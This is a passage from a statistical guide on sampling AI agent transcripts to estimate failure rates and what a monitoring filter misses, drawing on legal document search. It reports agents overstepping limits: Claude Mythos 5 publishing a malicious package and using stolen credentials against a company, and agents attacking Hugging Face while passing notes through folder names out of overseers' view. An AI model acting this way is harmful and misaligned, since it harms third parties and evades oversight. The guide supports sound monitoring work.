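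Drawing individual runs at random is the best default, because most questions are about the share of runs that failed. It can be slow because the reader has to understand a new task for almost every transcript. Drawing tasks at random and reading all their runs saves that effort and shows how consistently an agent misbehaves, but the sample may miss a fault that occurs in only a few tasks.

Anthropic's three July incidents involved six runs, and each incident came from a different exercise. A random sample of a tenth of all runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six. A random sample of a tenth of the exercises, with reviewers reading every run in them, would have had only about a 27% chance of including any of the three. But if the second sample had included the exercise with four relevant runs, reviewers would have seen all four and learned that the attack was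 repeatable.

Failures can also cluster by model. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of hacking exercises, outright refusals were concentrated in two of the nine models. Reviewers who picked two models at random and read all 1,420 of their transcripts would have had a 58% chance of including neither of those two. The institute began by reading failed runs from ten tasks. It later suggested that one way to improve its review was to use a sampling procedure that bounds how common a feature is.

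An environment is the software setting in which an agent works, including its machines, tools and network connections, and many runs may share one. If the suspected fault is in the environment, such as an open internet connection, the environment is the unit to sample. Runs in the same environment usually have the same connection, so checking one run in each of 200 environments gives much more information than checking 200 runs in one environment.

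Reviewers may need to sample actions within a very long transcript. The transcript of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package has 1,881 actions. According to Anthropic, Claude decided on the plan at actions 60 to 69, published the package between actions 1,395 and 1,450, and harvested credentials and used them against a real company between actions 1,456 and 1,560. A reviewer who read only the first and last 100 actions would have seen the decision and part of a later attempt to publish another package, but not the intrusion.

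Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns before and after a moment of interest. A reviewer who did this at 20 randomly chosen actions would read at most 220 actions, or 12% of the transcript. They would have a 72% chance of landing in or next to the stretch in which Claude took and used the credentials, but would still have to recognise it without the context of the preceding thousand actions.

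Sampling individual actions is a poor way to estimate the failure rate per run, because longer runs are more likely to be drawn. In a random draw from all the actions in a pool, a run of 1,881 actions is 94 times as likely to be picked as a run of 20. Samples from the same run also tend to be correlated. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from selected actions and questioned the model about harm, it noted that more samples from the same actions would add very little precision, because the answers were highly correlated.

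### Correcting for misreading

All these calculations assume that whoever reads a run judges it correctly, but people often don't. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, but only eight conversations were on both lists. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a genuine defect.

Finding no failures in a sample is weaker evidence of a low failure rate if readers miss some failures. If they recognise a share s of the failures they read, the upper limit from the rule of three rises from 3 ÷ n to 3 ÷ (n × s). For 200 runs with no failures found, a reader who catches 80% of failures gives a limit of 1.9% instead of 1.5%. Mohl and colleagues used the same reasoning to decide how many transcripts to review. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more, they needed human readers with the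 same 80% catch rate to find no failures in about 75 transcripts, or an AI reviewer that caught half to find none in about 120.

False alarms raise the estimated failure rate, and they matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 0.2% of runs contain a failure, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of failures but wrongly marks 1% of sound runs. In a random sample of 10,000 runs, it would catch about 16 of the 20 or so failures and wrongly mark about 100 sound runs. The measured rate would be about 1.16%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 86% of the marked runs would be false alarms. With these error rates, the measured rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 4.8%.

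Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If p is the true prevalence, s the share of failures the reader catches and f the share of sound runs it wrongly marks, then:

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, (1.158% − 1%) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) gives 0.2%, the correct answer. But the correction works only because the false alarm rate is known exactly. If the team believed the rate was 0.9%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.33%, and if it believed the rate was 1.2%, the corrected prevalence would be negative. To estimate a false alarm rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 sound runs, nearly four times the sample they are trying to correct.

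Two recent studies based their corrections on few labelled cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated its classifier's false alarm rate from three errors in 94 cases, or 3.2%, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below that. With so few cases, the real false alarm rate could be about 1% to 9%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one set of corrections relied on only three labelled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction also doesn't help when a filter flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that it gives a rate of zero or less for their gate, which flagged nothing, although people had confirmed 23 defects in the same conversations.

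*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the sample and the judge's error rates. In one of its examples, it takes about 200 human-labelled answers to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval of about that width may be adequate for a test score, but it is far too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 0.2%.

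A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Using one set of error rates for both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model is worse.

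Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders in its September analysis and trusted comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. But comparisons are more reliable only if the grader makes the same errors in both conditions.

Fiedler found that a different estimator, PPI++, was more stable when the judge is weak. It starts with the failure rate in a set of human-labelled runs, then adjusts it based on how the failure rate measured by the AI judge differs between that set and the full sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead limits how bad the judge's error rates can be. This reduces variance most when labels are scarce, but introduces a small bias.

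Having the same AI reviewer rate an item again is much less useful. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times. On one test, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

When failures are rare, the simplest way to remove false alarms is to have a person read every run in the sample that the AI marked. In the example, that is 116 of the 10,000 runs. If the person judges them correctly, 16 confirmed failures remain, a rate of 0.16%. That is still a fifth too low because the AI missed four failures, but the team no longer needs to know the false alarm rate to the nearest tenth of a percentage point.

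## Choosing between random, targeted and mixed samples

Random samples show how often failures occur, and flagged runs provide more failures to study, so a team with limited reading time has to divide that time between them.

### Three ways to spend 1,000 readings

Reading 1,000 runs at 15 minutes each would take one person more than six weeks. In the invented pool, a team could choose the 1,000 at random from all 100,000 runs, choose them at random from the 2,000 flagged runs, or read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged runs. The table shows the average number of failures each choice would find.

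| Runs read | Loud | Quiet | Unforeseen | Chance of at least one unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the whole pool | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 1,000 flagged | 190 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | 95 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 23% |

Reading only flagged runs finds 200 failures, compared with six for random reading. The mixed sample finds about 101, nearly all of them in its flagged half. Its 500 unflagged runs produce about one failure, and the chance that they include an unforeseen failure is just under one in four.

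Giving up about 100 known failures for that chance is a good trade if the team wants to understand how its agent fails. Engineers who have studied 95 loud failures will probably learn little from another 95, but one unforeseen failure gives them something new to search for. It is a bad trade if every failure has a victim to warn, because all the victims need the warning equally.

### When a filter beats chance

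The gap between the first two rows follows from a simple rule. Let the pool hold N runs, including K failures of one kind, and let the filter flag F runs with recall r for that kind. On average, n readings find:

from the whole pool: n × K ÷ N

from the flagged runs: n × (K × r) ÷ F

Dividing the second by the first gives:

gain from targeting = r ÷ (F ÷ N) = recall ÷ flag rate

A targeted sample finds more failures of a given kind than a random one when the filter's recall for that kind exceeds its flag rate. A filter that flagged runs at random would have a recall equal to its flag rate, so the targeted sample finds more when the filter does better than chance on that kind of failure.

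The filter flags 2% of runs in the invented pool, so the gain is 95% ÷ 2%, or 47.5, for loud failures and 13.3% ÷ 2%, or 6.7, for quiet ones. Although the filter misses 87% of quiet failures, reading its flagged runs turns up nearly seven times as many of them as reading the same number of runs at random. Catching just four of the 150 quiet failures would have been enough to beat random reading. Most filters flag only a small share of runs, so even a poor one usually finds more failures of the kinds it was built to catch than random reading does.

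The gain is at most 1 ÷ flag rate. That limit is 50 here and about 52 for the first scan in Anthropic's widest search. A filter that flags nearly everything gains almost nothing over random sampling, even if its recall is high. Anthropic's product classifiers flagged nearly everything in its hacking exercises.

A targeted sample misses any kind of failure that its filter never flags. It can also contain fewer failures than a random sample when those failures look more normal than the average run. If a search for error messages flags 5% of all runs but only 2% of those in which the agent wrongly reports success, the flagged runs will contain, on average, 60% fewer of these failures than a random sample of the same size.

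Teams rarely know a filter's recall for each kind of failure, but they can get the same ratio by dividing that kind's rate among flagged runs by its rate in the whole pool. For quiet failures that is 1% ÷ 0.15%, or 6.7 again. The rule gives averages, and it holds only until reviewers have read all the flagged runs.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, list five ways to choose runs, ordered from the most exploratory to the most targeted:

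1. Draw runs at random.
2. Group similar runs and take examples from each group.
3. Read runs with extreme values, such as a long delay or many tool calls.
4. Read runs that a classifier marks as likely failures.
5. Read runs that received negative user feedback.

They advise starting near the top of the list, relying more on targeted signals as the team learns, and keeping some random runs in every batch. This is practical advice that isn't based on measurements, but the rule supports keeping the random runs. Random reading gives every failure a chance of being found, and so does grouping if the examples are picked at random from each group. The other three methods can leave whole kinds of failure with no chance of being found.

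### Weighting a mixed sample

In a stratified sample, reviewers divide the pool into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. The 500/500 split is a stratified sample with two strata. Reviewers can also stratify to make sure they see enough of a rare but important group. For example, if mental health crises make up only 5% of a chatbot's conversations, Dubois and colleagues advise sampling those conversations at a higher rate.

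Stratification also helps when testing a filter or an AI reviewer. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compares two ways of testing a grader on work that is 95% routine, 3% borderline and 2% defective. An ordinary sample of 100 items contains about two defects, so missing one changes the grader's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 items of each type, one missed defect changes it by 2.5 points.

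The price is that the sample no longer resembles the pool. Someone who simply counted failures in the 500/500 sample would find about 101 in 1,000 runs and report a failure rate of 10%, when it is really 0.6%. In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general correction, which weights each item by the inverse of its probability of selection:

estimated total = sum of (1 ÷ probability of selection) over all the failures found

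A flagged run has a 500 in 2,000 chance of selection, so each flagged failure in the sample counts as four. An unflagged run has a 500 in 98,000 chance, so each unflagged failure counts as 196. On average, the sample contains 100 flagged failures, which count as 400, and 1.02 unflagged failures, which count as 200, giving the correct total of 600.

The correction works only if every run in the pool had a known chance of selection greater than zero. If a team reads only flagged runs, the other 98,000 have no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for their absence. The team also can't apply the correction to runs that somebody picked because they looked interesting, since their chance of selection is unknown.

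A team should therefore record each run's stratum and probability of selection as it draws the sample, as *Harness-Bench* (2026) does. It tests models with different harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent. For its main error analysis, it selected 80 runs of each combination of model and harness, 20 with full marks and 60 without, for a total of 5,600. It spread the 60 across three score bands and included each type of task at least twice in each band where enough runs existed.

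Weighting can change the estimated error rate in a design like this. Suppose a combination has 200 full-mark runs and 100 others, and reviewers find a certain error in two of the 20 full-mark runs they read and 12 of the 60 others they read. The unweighted rate is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%. But each full-mark run they read represents ten runs and each of the others represents 1.67, so the weighted estimate is 40 out of 300, or 13.3%.

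Large weights also let a single run change the estimate a lot. In the 500/500 split, 36% of samples will contain no unflagged failures, and the estimate will then be about 400 instead of 600. If a reader mistakes one sound unflagged run for a failure, the estimate rises by 196, so a second person should check every failure found among the unflagged runs.

### The best split depends on the aim

To find as many failures as possible, the team should read all the flagged runs before any unflagged ones. It will find an average of 0.2 failures per flagged run, compared with 0.002 per unflagged run.

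To estimate the total number of failures, the team should divide its readings among the strata in proportion to each stratum's size times its standard deviation. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that this gives the most precise estimate. When each reading is classed as either a failure or not, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the failure rate in the stratum.

| Stratum | Runs | Failure rate | Standard deviation | Runs × standard deviation | Share of readings |
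|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 20% | 0.400 | 800 | 15% |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 0.204% | 0.045 | 4,423 | 85% |

Neyman allocation therefore puts about 850 of the 1,000 readings on unflagged runs. Individual flagged runs are much less predictable, but there are so few that 150 readings are enough to estimate their total fairly precisely. Most of the uncertainty about the pool comes from the unflagged runs, where 200 failures have to be estimated from the handful in the sample.

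The next table compares several splits. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true total of 600.

| Flagged runs read | Unflagged runs read | Failures found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 | No valid estimate |
| 900 | 100 | 180 | 442 |
| 500 | 500 | 101 | 200 |
| 153 | 847 | 32 | 164 |
| 20 | 980 | 6 | 227 |
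| Simple random sample of 1,000 | | 6 | 243 |

The 900/100 split gives a much worse estimate of the total than a simple random sample, which doesn't use the filter at all. Its random portion is so small that it gives a team almost no information about the total and only a small chance of finding something unexpected. The split may still be the most tempting choice, since it finds nearly as many cases as reading flagged runs alone and appears to cover the rest of the pool.

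Neyman's formula requires the failure rates that the team is trying to estimate, but a rough guess will do. If the team believed that only 0.05% of unflagged runs were failures, a quarter of the true rate, it would read 733 of them instead of 847, and the standard error would rise only from 164 to 169. The team should avoid guessing zero, because under the formula it would then read none of the unflagged runs.

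A team can replace the guess with a small pilot sample, but pooling the pilot with the later readings tends to make the estimated total too low. If the pilot happens to find no failures among the unflagged runs, the team reads few more of them and the low estimate stands. If it happens to find several, the team reads many more, which corrects the high estimate. The team can avoid this bias by using the pilot only to set the split, but then the estimate can't include the pilot's readings.

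### Active testing

An AI model can score every run in the pool, whereas a filter only sorts runs into two groups. In active testing, a model called the surrogate predicts the outcome for each item, and people are then more likely to label the items for which it predicts a large error. Weights based on each item's probability of selection correct for the uneven sampling. Active testing is a finer version of stratified sampling because each item can have its own probability.

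In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used the method to measure how well language models classify text, for example as hateful or harmless. With up to 400 labels, their estimates typically had 32% less error than estimates from random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for choosing test items for a model ten times its size, so the scoring can take much less compute than running the model under test.

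Active testing did badly in one case, which the researchers traced to many wrong labels in the test. They also devised a way to judge from a single round of testing how far off the estimate might be. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, so a team that relied on them would be somewhat overconfident.

The method works less well for generated text than for classification. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried two adaptations of Berrada and colleagues' approach on four question-and-answer tests, and neither beat random selection. They attribute this to the weights on individual questions. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the model under test, that question is unlikely to be selected but gets a very large weight if it is. A few such questions can dominate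 the estimate.

Their alternative is stratified sampling. A smaller model answers every question ten times, and the researchers sort the questions into five groups by how much those answers differ in meaning. They then approximate Neyman allocation, using the smaller model's consistency in place of the unknown standard deviations, and draw questions at random within each group. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same precision. On one test, for example, it needed 144 labels instead of 200.

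They also add a constant to the formula so that a group doesn't lose nearly all its labels when the smaller model's answers are always consistent. Log reviewers need the same protection for runs that a filter marks as safe.

### Prediction-powered inference

Active testing uses a model's scores before people read anything. Prediction-powered inference uses them afterwards. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines it, the method combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one to get a more precise estimate. In its basic form:

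estimated rate = average prediction over the pool + average of (human verdict − prediction) over the sample

The second term measures how wrong the predictions are and corrects for it. If every flag in the invented pool counts as a prediction of failure, the average prediction is 2%. A random sample of 1,000 contains, on average, 16 false alarms and two failures that the filter missed, so the predictions are too high by 14 in 1,000, or 1.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from 2% gives 0.6%, which is correct.

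But the standard error of the estimated total is about 420, compared with 243 if the team ignores the filter and counts the failures in the sample. The estimate is less precise because the number of false alarms in the sample varies by chance, and false alarms greatly outnumber failures.

The refined version, PPI++, multiplies each prediction by a weight chosen to suit the predictions' quality. The best weight here is about 0.2, because only about a fifth of flagged runs are failures. This weight lowers the standard error to 227, the same as for the stratified sample of 20 flagged and 980 unflagged runs. Both methods use the same information from the filter, so combining them would not lower the standard error further.

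Liu, Zou and colleagues found nearly the same overlap in real data (*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, 2026). They used three collections of human preferences between AI answers, plus judgments of whether the cited evidence supported answers from 19 AI systems. People had already labelled every item, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal only those a method selected, and compare its estimate with the true value.

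One study used an AI score to divide the items into ten strata, labelled a quarter of each stratum, and took a weighted average. Adding the best fixed correction based on the scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Allocating labels out of proportion to the strata's sizes sometimes helped more, but it could also make estimates worse when human judgments varied a lot among items with confident scores and the method assigned those items too few labels.

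A more elaborate active method beat a random baseline for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple stratified average for only four. Studies that compare a new method only with random selection can therefore make the method look more useful than it is. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with the simple method, which uses a proportional sample within strata and a weighted average of the human labels.

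That recommendation may not apply to rare failures. In the invented pool, Neyman allocation reduces the squared error by almost half compared with proportional allocation, because the failure rate is about 100 times as high in one stratum as in the other. By contrast, preferences between two answers vary far less from group to group. The warning about confident scores does apply to rare failures, because leaving a run unflagged amounts to classifying it as sound.

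Most work on prediction-powered inference assumes that earlier results don't affect which items people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking*. Reviewers who follow up a discovery by reading similar runs break this assumption, and should either keep those runs out of the estimate or use a newer method designed for such cases. A judge may also make different errors on different kinds of run. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* accounts for this with a stratified version of its method, which performed better than the alternatives when error patterns varied.

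### What legal document search shows

The most direct tests of random against targeted selection come from lawsuits, where lawyers may have to find nearly all the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands. The lawyers read and label some documents to train an algorithm, the algorithm scores the rest, and the lawyers then read those with high scores. The dispute was about which documents to label for training.

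*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared a targeted and a random method on eight searches in collections of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. A simulated lawyer supplied labels from earlier reviews. In the targeted method, the lawyer started with 1,000 documents from a keyword search, then repeatedly read the 1,000 highest-scoring documents, and the algorithm retrained after each batch. In the random method, the lawyer trained the algorithm on random documents, then read the rest in order of score. The researchers counted how many documents the lawyer had to read, including those used for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones.

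| Search | Share of documents that are relevant | Keyword start, then highest scores | Random start, then highest scores | Random training throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 56,000 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6,000 | 637,000 | 99,000 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 35,000 |
| A | 0.36% | 11,000 | 15,000 | 85,000 |
| B | 1.52% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
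| C | 0.48% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| D | 3.92% | 18,000 | 19,000 | 37,000 |

Training on randomly chosen documents took about 1.8 to 16.5 times as much reading as the targeted method, even though the researchers chose the best amount of random training in hindsight. The largest gap was in search 203, where relevant documents were rarest. A random start also failed badly in that search. Only two of its 1,000 documents were relevant, which was too few to get the algorithm started, and serious AI failures are often even rarer.

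Supporters of training on randomly chosen documents worried that documents chosen by a lawyer would be unrepresentative and would teach the algorithm to overlook some kinds of relevant material. In *Comparing Active Learning to Random Sampling*, Tredennick and Noel trace this argument to an article by Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks on lawyers' duties under a federal court rule.

Cormack and Grossman reply that random samples can also miss some kinds of relevant documents. In their example, a collection holds a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each is relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain, on average, about ten relevant emails and one relevant spreadsheet, with a 37% chance of no relevant spreadsheets. An algorithm trained on a sample with none might learn to treat spreadsheets as irrelevant.

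e-Discovery Team, in *Latest Grossman and Cormack Study Proves Folly of Using Random Search* (2014), thought the study had proved the obvious. Webber, in *Random vs active selection of training examples in e-discovery*, objected that the study partly conflated how to choose the first training documents with how to choose later ones. Its results allow a reader to separate the two questions. In seven of the eight searches, a random start added little or no review work as long as the lawyer then read the highest-scoring documents, so most of the reduction in work came from the later choices.

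Roitblat, who worked for a company that sold review software, argued that random training had advantages. The researchers answered their critics in *Talking Turkey* and released another comparison of four protocols on RCV1-v2, a public collection of news stories. In *After the eDiscovery Turkey*, Roitblat complained that they had still not addressed his fundamental questions.

Four of the eight searches, labelled A to D, also have a weakness. They came from real legal cases, and documents that no earlier reviewer had looked at counted as irrelevant, so finding a kind of document that everyone had missed could not improve a method's score. The other four used a stratified random sample of documents, checked by people and weighted by the Horvitz-Thompson method. Random training did worse in all four of these too, but the researchers relied on random selection to measure how well targeted selection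 had worked.

A later study, *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Huber-Fliflet and colleagues, 2019), compared training an algorithm on the highest-scoring documents, on those it was least certain about, and on random ones. It used five real cases in which lawyers had read every document. The researchers concluded that random sampling was effective, especially where relevant documents were rare, and that their results had debunked the myth that training on the highest-scoring documents is superior.

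In their own figures, however, random training required the most reading in all five cases, whether the goal was to find 75% or 90% of the relevant documents. The gap was largest in the two cases where relevant documents were rarest. In one of these, finding 75% required reading 29.3% of the collection with random training and 19.8% with training on the highest-scoring documents, a difference of about 38,000 documents.

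Random training reached its best result after fewer rounds of retraining, in one case 13 instead of 181. Mahoney, Huber-Fliflet and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies*, also found that selecting documents at random, or selecting uncertain ones, could reach the best stopping point much earlier than selecting the highest-scoring ones. Fewer rounds save computing time and make a project easier to manage, but they don't necessarily reduce the amount of reading.

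In a separate test, Chhatwal and colleagues measured how well each algorithm classified documents outside its training set. Training on random documents often worked better than training on the highest-scoring ones, because it exposed the algorithm to a wider range of material. A team looking for cases now should still read the runs its filter scores highest, but a team building a filter for future logs should include random or uncertain runs in its training data.

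Legal search is like searching for more failures of a known kind. The relevant documents all relate to a written request, so finding some makes it easier to find others. But an unforeseen failure may have nothing in common with the known ones, so an algorithm that keeps selecting runs like those already found may never find it.

### The missing comparison on AI transcripts

Few researchers, if any, have published the equivalent experiment on AI transcripts, in which reviewers read a random and a targeted selection from the same pool and compare the failures they find. The active testing experiments come closest, but they measured average performance on short answers that could be checked against a key or existing human labels. Incident reviewers may have to read an agent's ten-hour run to find out whether the agent harmed anyone. For now, the case for targeting in incident review rests on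 the arithmetic of recall and flag rates and on the results from legal search.

A team that reads a mixed sample can make part of the comparison from its own results. In the 500/500 split, finding about 100 failures among the flagged runs and one among the unflagged would clearly show that the filter helps overall. The difference for quiet failures, about five against 0.7, would be much less certain, and the team would need to read more runs to compare the rarer kinds of failure.

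The comparison is fair only if readers judge both groups the same way. Dubois and colleagues advise that people checking an AI reviewer's work should ideally not see its verdicts, and that researchers checking their own tools should randomize the order of the items. Cormack and Grossman note that the share of relevant documents in a batch can influence a human reader's judgment, an effect their simulated lawyer could not reproduce. A reader who knows a batch is unflagged and has just read 300 sound runs may miss a failure in the next one. If the team shuffles the two groups together, about one run in ten will contain a failure, and readers won't know which runs the filter flagged.

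## Estimating what a search has missed

A team can count the failures its search found and the false alarms it raised, but not the failures it missed. A 1985 study of lawyers showed that experienced searchers can badly misjudge how much they have missed.

### Lawyers who thought they had found most of the evidence

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched documents for words and combinations of words. They tested it on almost 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company had assembled for its defence in a lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, described the lawsuit as a $237 million dispute over building the San Francisco area's rapid transit system.

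Two of the company's lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They could ask for as many new searches as they liked, and a request was complete only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. Blair and Maron then estimated recall for 40 of the requests. It averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

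Precision averaged 79%, meaning that about four in five of the documents the lawyers read were useful. This helps explain their confidence that the search seemed to be working. People who find a lot on a subject tend to assume that little remains hidden, which Blair calls the "fallacy of abundance", a phrase he takes from the information scientist Don Swanson.

In one request, the paralegals searched for the word "accident", but many documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". People criticising others tended to write "accident", while those who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, used softer words, so the search was more likely to miss their documents. A keyword search of AI transcripts can miss an attack in the same way when the agent describes it as "diagnostics".

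To estimate recall, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that the lawyers' searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of everything left over would have had to be unmanageably large. Instead, they sampled where missed documents were most likely to be. If a search had required four terms, they looked at documents that contained some but not all of them, which gave 14 combinations to sample from. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing whether they came from a search or from the sample.

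A log reviewer can borrow this method. If a filter flags runs that contain a public network address, a login attempt and a large data transfer, the reviewer can sample runs that contain only one or two of these. But such a sample can reveal only failures that resemble the ones already found. Blair and Maron's samples had the same limit, so apart from sampling error, the lawyers' recall could not have been higher than 20%. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the missed documents. If they found exactly half, the lawyers' real recall was about 11%.

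Blair points out that an evaluator who measures recall this way and makes little effort to find missed documents will find few of them and report high recall. IBM claimed that its internal studies had shown recall of 80% to 90%. Blair and Maron's study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. They spent more than 40 hours searching for documents on a single subject, which appeared under five different names, before they ran out of time.

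Salton (1986), a pioneer of automatic text search, replied that this level of performance was typical of working systems and even rather good. His reply addresses what to expect from a search program, but it doesn't explain the gap between the lawyers' belief and their results. AI reviewers handle synonyms much better than STAIRS did, so the 20% figure can't be assumed to apply to them. But a team that reads only flagged runs is in the same position as the lawyers, because it can't tell from those runs what the search missed.

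To estimate recall, the team needs failures that did not come from the search. It can find them by reading a random sample of unflagged runs, checking a separate record, or running a second search, or it can create them.

### Reading a sample of the unflagged runs

Suppose the team working on the invented pool has read all 2,000 flagged runs and found 400 failures. It then reads a random 500 of the 98,000 unflagged runs and finds one more failure. Each run in this sample represents 196 unflagged runs, so the team estimates that the filter missed 196 failures. The true number is 200. Estimated recall is 400 ÷ 596, or 67%, which matches the true recall to the nearest percent.

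The team can't know that it has been so lucky, because one failure is very little evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among unflagged runs is about 0.005% to 1.1%, which corresponds to 5 to 1,090 missed failures and a recall of 99% to 27%.

| Failures found in 500 unflagged runs | Chance of this result | Estimated failures missed | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
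|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% | 36% to 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 196 | 67% | 27% to 99% |
| 2 | 19% | 392 | 51% | 22% to 89% |
| 3 | 6% | 588 | 40% | 19% to 77% |

More than a third of the time, the team would find nothing and might report that its filter had caught every failure. If it read 4,900 unflagged runs and found ten failures, the interval would narrow to between 52% and 81%. At 15 minutes per run, reading them would take 1,225 hours instead of 125.

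Lawyers often report the result of this test as the elusion rate, the share of unflagged documents that turn out to be relevant. When failures are rare, this rate is low however bad the filter is, so readers also need the estimated number of missed failures. Here the elusion rate is 0.2%, but only 0.6% of all the runs in the pool are failures, so even a filter that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 0.6%.

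The team can get a somewhat more precise estimate from 500 readings by first dividing the unflagged runs into two groups. Suppose an AI reviewer marks 8,000 of them as slightly suspicious, and these contain 150 of the 200 missed failures. If the team reads 250 runs from each group and weights the results by group size, the standard error of its estimate falls from about 200 missed failures to about 150. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 90,000 runs not marked as suspicious. A team that sampled only the suspicious runs, as Blair and Maron did, would get a more precise estimate, but only of the failures among those runs. On average it would estimate 150 missed failures and a recall of 73%, which is too high.

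### Tracing messages from the Hugging Face attack

Reviewers can sometimes use a separate record to learn what a search missed, with much less reading. After the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research used one to find out how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts OpenAI had chosen for the investigation.

The investigators first visited OpenAI from July 29 to 31 and started with about 80 transcripts. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 others, for a total of about 285. On their second visit, on August 5 and 6, they learned that OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, they had warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how the set was assembled or how complete it was.

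The separate record was the agents' message board. The agents left each other notes in a store of software packages, and OpenAI explains that they wrote these notes into folder names. OpenAI copied the folder names from the store itself, so the copy included a message whether or not OpenAI's search had found the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

The investigators drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for each one's author. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six.

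Fifteen messages are too few for a precise answer. Tracing three of them gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 48% for the share of attack messages whose authors were in the set, and tracing six gives about 16% to 68%. With six, the investigators could no longer be sure that most of the activity was missing. For a more precise estimate, OpenAI drew 2,000 messages at random, kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Some failed traces were probably mistakes, so OpenAI put the true figure at roughly 30%.

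These mistakes work in the opposite direction from those in Blair and Maron's study. Their evaluators had to search for missed documents, and a careless search would have made recall look higher than it was. The investigators started from known messages and looked for their authors in the transcripts they already had, so a careless search made the set look less complete than it was. Underestimating completeness is usually the safer error for a reviewer deciding whether to ask for more data.

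On August 3, the investigators proposed a wider set of data, but told OpenAI they were happy to continue with the existing sets to move faster, as long as they could say what was incomplete. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing sets, saying the complete data would take substantially more time to reconstruct and share. On August 12, OpenAI sent them the result of its larger check and invited them back to study a fuller set. Its simpler search, for the location of the message board, found 1,196 transcripts from July 7 to 13, with 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Many were already in the earlier set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

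The investigators then drew a new random sample of 100 messages and told an AI agent to search exhaustively, trying other methods if the first ones failed. It traced 93 messages to the specific action that had posted them. Six more came from an agent in the set or a script one had written, although the AI agent couldn't find the moment of posting. The remaining message had no identifiable author.

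| Transcripts in the set | Messages checked | Traced to an agent in the set |
|---|---|---|
| About 285 | 15 about the attack | 3, later 6 |
| About 285 | About 300 about the attack | 25% |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 99 |

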